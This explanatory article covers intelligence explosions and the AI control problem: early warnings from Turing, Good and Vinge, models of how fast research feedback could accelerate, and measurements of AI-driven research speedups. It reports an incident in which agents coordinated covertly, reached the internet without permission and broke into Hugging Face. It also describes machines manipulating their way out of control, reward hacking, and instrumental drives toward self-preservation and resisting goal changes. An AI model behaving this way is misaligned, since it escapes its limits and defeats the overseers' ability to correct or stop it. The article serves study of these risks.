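# Preparing to control AI before an intelligence explosion

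## What are an intelligence explosion and the control problem?

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems doing AI research speed up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The control problem is how humans can keep the ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems more capable than themselves. Writers have linked the two since the 1950s, because an explosion could produce such systems quickly and leave people little time to learn how to control them. For most of that period, no machine could do research. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that leading companies expect AI systems to develop their own successors, with no human in the loop, in 2027 or 2028.

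### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an explosion by its pace. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. Recursive self-improvement would drive the explosion. In this feedback loop, AI systems help build better AI systems, which amount to a larger and faster research workforce and so help build still better ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

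The loop can work by improving hardware or software. Better chips take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use an improved AI system for further research almost at once. Most of the present discussion therefore concerns an explosion driven by software alone.

A loop of this kind may not lead to an explosion. Better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips without causing one, and research in many fields gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Economists measure the balance between this feedback and the growing difficulty of research with the returns to research effort, or r. This is the number of times software efficiency (the AI work that a given amount of computing power yields) doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

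Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, but each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is 1, the workforce doubles along with the work, and progress continues at a constant rate. If r is 1.5, the workforce grows by a factor of 2<sup>1.5</sup>, about 2.8, so the next doubling of effort takes only about 70% as long as the last. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows by a factor of about 1.4, so the next doubling takes about 40% longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

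So automating AI research and setting off an intelligence explosion are different events. Automation is well under way. According to Anthropic figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues, the company's AI model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains are not yet large enough to trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. Whether full automation would be enough to trigger one depends on r and on several possible bottlenecks, such as computing power for experiments.

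An intelligence explosion is also distinct from the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, though people confuse the two. Superintelligence could in principle arrive after decades of steady progress, without an explosion, and an explosion could start and then stall well short of superintelligence. AI could also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics or computer security, long before it does so in nearly all of them. The distinction matters for planning because superintelligence would raise the control problem however quickly it arrived, while an explosion would also take away the time to notice mistakes and fix them.

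### Control, alignment and oversight

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. It is one way to solve the control problem, because a system disposed to accept correction does not have to be forced to accept it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that no company has a method that reliably achieves alignment. Containment is another approach, in which a developer limits what a system can access, monitors what it does and keeps the means to shut it down. These measures can work on a system with bad goals, at least while it is not capable enough to get round them. Many researchers use "AI control" to mean only containment, which causes some confusion because the control problem covers both approaches.

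Humans could lose control of AI even after someone had solved alignment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that ordinary malfunctions could still cause this, because developers cannot rule them out beforehand. OpenAI has warned that careless recursive self-improvement could leave humans unable to oversee research that they no longer understand, which could happen even if no AI were scheming. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, since enough disruption would itself end human control.

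Oversight is how people see what AI systems and their developers do, judge it and intervene. It can weaken even while people can still shut the systems down. At Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Those 50 are around one in a million, or fewer, of all records of AI activity, flagged or not. The company can presumably still stop its AI systems, but it is less clear that anyone would know when to do so.

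Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system, or can do so only at extreme cost. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which might be temporary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment by Bengio and colleagues, sets a higher bar. It requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the difference between "costly" and "impossible", which is reasonable because responders have options only if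 control can still be regained.

Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. Deviations cause some harm but are easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Pistillo and colleagues count a series of incidents in 2026 as the first bounded cases. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that year in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were supposed to take cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether the break-in counts as great damage is debatable, but it was clearly far from strict loss of control.

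### Early calls to prepare, 1951 to 2014

The worry that machines will take control is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule people and recommended destroying all of them. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had Butler in mind when he wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. Turing suggested that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". It is hard to say how literally he meant this. *Irony with a Point*, an article on Turing's intelligent machines, places the remark in a passage about intellectuals who would fear for their jobs. Either way, Turing proposed no safeguards.

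Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came much closer to a programme. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, when criticism is useless. He compared the human operator to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react. People therefore need timely information as well as the power to stop a machine, because with a fast one they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener concluded that human understanding of machines has to advance in step with their performance, and that before people start a process too fast to interrupt, they should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

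The control problem can arise without an intelligence explosion, or even without machines smarter than people. Wiener based his case for preparing only on the speed of machines. His evidence was a program that learned to beat its own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he thought humans would keep some kind of advantage for a long time.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was made and asking it to design a better one. He thought an "explosive" development of science would follow, far faster than any before, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He wanted there to be only one such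 machine, controlled by the United Nations. He acknowledged that machines might reach a limit and be merely "fantastically useful", but he expected otherwise.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its classic form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. People would thus never have to invent anything again, provided that the first ultraintelligent machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

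The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises establish a loop, but whether it speeds up or fades depends on how quickly research gets harder, which his argument does not address. The closing condition is just as important, and many people who quote him leave it out, as the writer James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. For example, the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, ends its quotation just before "provided". This omission turns the sentence into an unconditional promise, when Good had made it depend on a problem that he had not solved and expected the machine to solve for him. His reasoning is somewhat circular, because people would have to trust the machine's advice on how to control it before they had any control over it. Good still favoured building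 one, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on doing so soon.

Five years later, Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), reproduces the key passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good argued that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the consequences would be so large that it was not too early to think about them, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He also explained why cutting the power might fail. The machine could gain control through a series of steps that each looked like good advice at the time. It could recommend well-paid older men with no fear for their jobs as its operators, later replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed or eventually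 imprisoned. By 1998, Barrat found, Good suspected that the word "survival" in his 1965 opening should read "extinction", since international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and objected that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He thought confinement would fail because a mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out, and that laws against building such a mind would only ensure that somebody else built it first. But he thought people could still set the initial conditions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this the central hope. He argued that human fate could come to depend on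 machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, but that humans have the advantage of making the first move.

The forecasts in these texts have a mixed record. The one for 1978 was wrong, and no ultraintelligent machine was built by the end of the twentieth century, though Good thought in 1965 that one probably would be. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended. A sceptic can fairly reply that people have been calling for urgent preparation for more than half a century. But the early authors had no machine to measure, and their arguments about speed and control never depended on the dates.

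### The question as a conditional

Those arguments leave open whether, if an intelligence explosion is plausible, keeping control of AI takes priority over other concerns about AI, and whether people must prepare to keep control before the explosion begins. Here, "plausible" means that the chance is large enough that ignoring it would be a mistake, even if an explosion is not likely. Good argued this way in 1970.

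Whether to expect an intelligence explosion, whether to put control first and whether to prepare early are separate questions. Someone may doubt that an explosion is coming and still put control first. Pistillo and colleagues hold that the risk from automated AI research does not depend on an explosion and could begin to appear today. Someone else may expect an explosion but worry more about who controls the AI systems than about losing control of them. Chan and colleagues argue firmly for preparing in advance because progress would be too fast for normal policymaking, but they do not rank loss of control above two other dangers, the erosion of checks on power and change too rapid for society to adapt to. A third person may expect an explosion and put control first but reject early preparation, believing that work done now will fit the eventual systems badly and that AI systems will do the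 safety research better when the time comes. This is close to Good's position in 1965, and it depends on his condition that the machines be docile.

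## How plausible is an intelligence explosion, and how fast could it go?

An intelligence explosion is plausible enough to plan for, though nobody has shown that it will happen. If published estimates of the returns to research effort hold up, the pace of AI software progress would rise tenfold within about one to three years of full automation. The same data could also mean that a shortage of computing power would slow progress even after AI systems do all the research. Measurements inside AI companies suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research substantially at one leading developer, but they are not enough to tell which reading is right.

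### From automated researchers to faster progress

Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on how many tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a company's AI systems can produce. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

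This estimate counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, most of which now serves customers. But even 1% of the central estimate would be 200,000 researchers, many times more than any AI company employs.

This workforce then improves the software by raising its efficiency or its capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines efficiency as research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, and capability as the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers, while capability gains let AI take over work that people still do.

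Chan and colleagues suggest judging how much a larger workforce would help by considering the reverse. If today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, progress would probably slow dramatically. This intuition is reasonable, but the two cases are not symmetrical, because many of a company's chips would sit idle with a tenth of the researchers, whereas ten times as many researchers would have to wait for chips.

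### How quickly the pace would rise

In a simple model, the speed of an explosion depends on r, the returns to research effort. Let S be software efficiency and C cumulative research effort, both set to 1 at the moment of full automation. S doubles r times whenever C doubles, so S = C<sup>r</sup>.

If the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, the effort added each month is proportional to S, because S determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. So C grows at the proportional rate kS/C, where k is a constant. S grows r times as fast as C in proportional terms, so its growth rate is g = rkS/C = rkC<sup>r−1</sup>. This is the pace of progress. It grows r − 1 times as fast as C does, and C itself grows at the rate g/r. Therefore:

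dg/dt = (1 − 1/r)g²

The right-hand side is positive only if r is above 1, which is why acceleration depends on that threshold. Starting from an initial pace g<sub>0</sub>, the solution is g = g<sub>0</sub>/[1 − (1 − 1/r)g<sub>0</sub>t]. The pace has risen tenfold when the expression in square brackets has fallen to 0.1, which happens at:

t = 0.9/[(1 − 1/r)g<sub>0</sub>]

Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. This makes g<sub>0</sub> about 0.154 a month (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4.5). The central estimates of r they cite range from 1.2 to 1.9.

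| r | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 35 months | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 18 months | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 12 months | 130-fold |

At r = 1.2, software would have to become a million times more efficient before progress was ten times faster (last column), and r would have to stay at 1.2 throughout. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually drop below 1 as progress approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are. A high r makes an explosion faster and less dependent on how much room for improvement is left.

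Chan and colleagues put the tenfold point at about 17 months, which they round to 1.5 years. At that point, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does now. They use an r of about 1.39, the average of the central estimates for three fields of AI. The formula above gives 21 months for that r, and the difference needs explaining.

Part of the difference comes from a second parameter, λ, which describes how strongly the current size of the workforce affects the current pace of progress. In the simple model, λ is 1, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.6. In their model, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, r is λ/β, and the factor in front of g² is λ − β. With a β of 1.01, this factor is 0.39, compared with 0.28 in the simple model, and the tenfold point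 comes after 15 months. The remaining two months come from rounding. Chan and colleagues add up nine doublings of software efficiency when 8.5 would be enough, and they count the first as taking the full 4.5 months, although progress would already be speeding up.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement that additional researchers may duplicate one another's work or struggle to divide it up, which would put λ below 1. If λ were 0.7 and r stayed at 1.39, the pace of progress would take 30 months to rise tenfold. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on how well a very large workforce can work in parallel.

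These times also depend on the starting pace. The calculation begins at today's pace, but the pace might jump immediately if millions of AI researchers replaced thousands of human ones. A threefold jump would cut every time in the table to a third.

### Diminishing returns

The estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of scientific papers as a proxy for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language modelling, and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. The central estimates are all above 1, but the 90% ranges are wide, and two of the three (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is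 entirely above 1.

Paper counts are a crude measure of research effort. Language models rely on residual connections, an idea from computer vision, so counting only language papers misses some of the research that improved these models. Ho and Whitfill so tried a second method, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Their inputs imply an r of about 0.95, just on the other side of the threshold. But this method ignores everything OpenAI learned from outsiders. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI did, as they suspect, including it would raise the estimate.

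Other biases are just as hard to estimate. Efficiency improved while computing power was also growing rapidly, and some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when training uses a lot of computing power. An estimate of r that credits such gains to research effort alone would be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

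The estimates are also an imperfect measure, because they track how much compute it takes to train a model, while the number of AI researchers that the chips can run depends on how much compute it takes to run one. The researchers' ability matters too. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably change very little. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, capability gains could speed up the loop more than the model of it accounts for.

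The equations come from economics, where the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an explosion, both would grow by orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the equations also imply that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once, which is absurd because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The estimates of r are therefore good evidence that diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, but weak evidence that one would happen and even weaker evidence of how fast it would be.

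### Computing power and data

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. If software progress depends on both research labour and experiments, a company that multiplies its labour while its chips stay fixed will make less progress than the simple model predicts. This is the most serious technical objection to a software-driven explosion. The figures that support it come from the same source as most of the optimistic values of r.

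In their appendix, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input at the leading companies, based on its share of spending. In a standard economic model, where extra labour always helps but cannot fully replace experiments, only the remaining third of r counts towards the feedback loop. This puts all their estimates below 1. A range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and at those values the pace of progress in the simple model halves within a year of full automation. There could still be a large jump at the start, but it would fade. Chan and colleagues leave computing power out of the calculation behind their 1.5 years, which they say is for simplicity.

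Much therefore depends on how far labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from data on four AI companies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, researchers can substitute for computing power quite easily. The second assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and in that version more of either input is of little use without more of the other. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is not possible in the second case. More efficient algorithms would not by themselves help, because they reduce the computing power each experiment needs but make the largest training runs bigger in the same proportion.

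It is unclear which case is closer to the truth. Small experiments can mislead, because some ideas work only at large scale. But human researchers already predict how large models will perform from much smaller ones, and millions of AI researchers might make these predictions better and choose their experiments more carefully.

A bottleneck can also limit an explosion without preventing one. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula that economists use for inputs that cannot fully replace each other, in this case researchers and compute. One parameter, ρ, measures how much a shortage of one input limits output, and more negative values mean a tighter limit. With ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. At that speed, a year's progress would take about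 12 days. If the two inputs have equal weight, the maximum speedup is 2 raised to the power −1/ρ, which is 32 for a ρ of −0.2 but only 2 for a ρ of −1. Nobody has measured ρ well, and a modest change in it makes the difference between an explosion and a doubling of the pace.

Data could be a constraint too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. Companies increasingly train models on their own successful attempts at problems, which works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI system can change a program and test whether it performs better. It suits biology less well, because feedback has to come from slow and expensive experiments.

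Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, the future of the loop depends on whether AI systems can keep producing better data for their successors, which past estimates of r hardly address.

### Tasks that resist automation

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research would go at most ten times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly. If people had to do a quarter of the work, research would go at most four times faster.

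Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that do not become more productive hold back the whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that efficiency gains alone eventually hit this limit, because making AI cheaper does not help with tasks that AI cannot perform. For progress to keep accelerating, AI also has to keep taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues (2026), whom Chan and colleagues cite, found that an explosion could in principle happen despite such bottlenecks if automation advanced fast enough. But their model included automated chip-making as well as software, so it only indirectly supports an explosion driven by software alone. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

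### Training runs and other delays

The largest training runs can take three months or more. Until a run ends, the company does its research with the previous generation of systems, however many of them it has.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers how such gaps between rounds of research affect an explosion. The gaps can affect which feedback loops diverge, meaning that they head for infinity at a definite date. The simple model diverges whenever r is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the one before and the times add up to a finite total. With r at 1.5, the date is about 19 months after full automation. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the model must stop being valid before then.

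If improved systems can join the research only once every three months, with r still at 1.5 and the same starting pace, progress becomes ten times faster in the ninth round, after 27 months instead of 18. Progress no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, because a finite number of rounds can produce only finite progress. But each round still brings a larger improvement than the last, so a fixed delay postpones the explosion by some months without preventing it.

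Companies may also be able to reduce the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model with further training, which takes less time than training a new one, or by making training more efficient so that each run is shorter. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### How much AI speeds up research today

The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI systems rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. But in August, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The two figures can differ this much because code is only one part of research, and an engineer who directs an AI system closely can have it write nearly all the code without handing over the project.

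OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI concludes that humans remain a core part of the research loop.

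METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. If that trend continued to the middle of 2028, the horizon would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. Chan and colleagues make a similar extrapolation.

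But time horizons are uncertain, and people often read too much into them. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its abilities. METR has since added harder tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses a deeper problem, which is that the original tasks were unlike real work because a computer could score every one, mistakes had few consequences, and no other agents were involved.

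METR's own update supports part of this criticism. It includes tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so these tasks may be what slows the loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more broadly that better performance on general tasks may not improve the particular activities that limit AI development.

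The most direct evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to METR, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

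METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before rests mainly on their scores on an index of benchmarks, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speedup look larger than it is. Some Anthropic employees estimated that AI let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence. People gave them casually, and someone who codes 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments and colleagues.

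Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

An intelligence explosion requires the help AI gives researchers to keep growing because of the progress it produces. If that help stayed fixed, progress would settle at a higher speed, such as twice the old pace. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

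Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and an internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements may be compatible if things changed quickly or if he meant something broader than a measurable speed-up. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but it also shows that AI can write most of a company's production code before the company's overall pace changes.

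Progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has also sped up. Using data that OpenAI published, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss, a measure of prediction error, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The measure does not depend on hand-picked tasks, but the loss was measured only on OpenAI's own code, and the loss alone is not enough to tell whether AI researchers, human researchers or more chips caused the faster fall.

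### Reasons to doubt an explosion

The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is improving but thinks forecasters have relied on the wrong evidence. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal work. In METR's tests, the best public models complete 27-hour tasks half the time, while OpenAI's agents succeed slightly less than half the time on real research tasks of two to four hours. At a success rate of 80%, which matters more for work that nobody will check closely, Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

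He is right about the level, and anyone who uses time horizons to predict when research will be automated should allow for the gap. The trend is less clear. OpenAI's agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they can handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is fast, though slower than METR's trend, which implies that it would nearly quadruple.

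Naam also estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is a useful way to put the sceptical case, because the disagreement is then about how strong the loop is, not whether it exists. Chan and colleagues agree that the loop is not yet strong enough, though they think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Strengthening it 5 to 10 times would take about 2.3 to 3.3 doublings, or 8 to 12 months if it strengthened as fast as METR's time horizons grow. But there is no evidence that it does, and DeepMind's report suggests that large gains in coding can leave the overall pace of progress almost unchanged.

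In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad offers a more general critique of the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim needs strong evidence of rapid growth over a long period, which its best-known philosophical defenders do not supply. He doubts that such growth would last because good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can stall a process, and physical limits eventually apply. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only roughly linear gains in performance, for instance in chess.

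Thorstad is right to put the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion, and his criticism shows that Good's "unquestionably" was unjustified. But the fact that ideas get harder to find does not rule out an explosion. Keeping up the growth in chip density took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, a standard example of diminishing returns. Yet density rose more than a million-fold over the same period, so r for chips was well above 1. This did not lead to an explosion because chips do not do research, whereas AI systems increasingly do. The linear gains in chess are a better objection, since they suggest that a thousand-fold improvement in software might produce AI researchers who are only somewhat better. Even then, running more of them could keep the software loop accelerating for a year or two.

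His critique is much stronger against an explosion that goes all the way to vastly superhuman intelligence than against a shorter one that compresses a few years of progress into months and then stalls. The shorter one could still be a serious problem for anyone trying to keep control of the systems involved.

AI researchers are also divided. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field et al., 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers at leading companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI systems would go from assistants to autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see more internal evidence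 but also work where belief in rapid progress is common and often profitable. A sample of 25 cannot show how likely an explosion is, and the interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

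## Why would control come before other concerns?

There is a strong case for working on control first, because some of the work would have to be ready before an intelligence explosion began. Control may also be the most important problem an explosion would raise, though the danger that a few people use AI to seize power is nearly as strong a candidate. The usual arguments do not show that control should get the largest share of money and effort.

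The case for putting control first has five premises:

1. An intelligence explosion would produce AI systems that can outmatch human institutions.
2. Such systems may pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. A loss of control could be permanent.
4. Success on other problems depends on keeping control.
5. Work done now changes the odds.

None of these five premises has to be certain, but the uncertainty compounds. If someone gives each one an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

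### Outmatching human institutions

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stop at the level of the best human scientists. Within a year, AI systems for the board game Go went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains.

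Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, made a similar case in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He thinks that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). These systems could use hacking, manipulation, new weapons and robots against governments.

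But being better at intellectual work does not necessarily make an AI able to overpower a government. A program can practise Go by playing millions of games against itself because the rules are fixed, but nobody can rehearse defeating an army that way. Governments would also have their own AI systems. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) expects a community of AI agents to restrain any hostile member, much as human communities do.

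These points make a takeover harder but do not rule it out. By the time AI systems were that capable, they would probably be running much of the software that governments and companies depend on. Copies of one model cannot restrain one another, because they share the same faults. AI systems might also work together, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

Much depends on how far the intelligence explosion goes. If it stopped after a few years' worth of progress, it might leave AI systems that people barely understand but governments could still defeat.

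### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them, and the reward only roughly matches what the developers want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives examples from simple systems. One agent was rewarded for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

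Many researchers think that even an odd, harmless-sounding goal, such as collecting keys, could be dangerous in a very capable system because of instrumental convergence. This means that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reproduces Bostrom's list of these steps: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

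Suppose one AI system aims to prove theorems, another to raise a company's sales and a third to collect keys. All three will get further with more money and computing power. They also have a reason to prevent people from switching them off, because they will achieve nothing more once they are off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of this point: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The systems have a reason to stop people from changing their goals too, because a system that no longer values keys will collect fewer of them. None of these reasons depends on a fear of death or a love of power.

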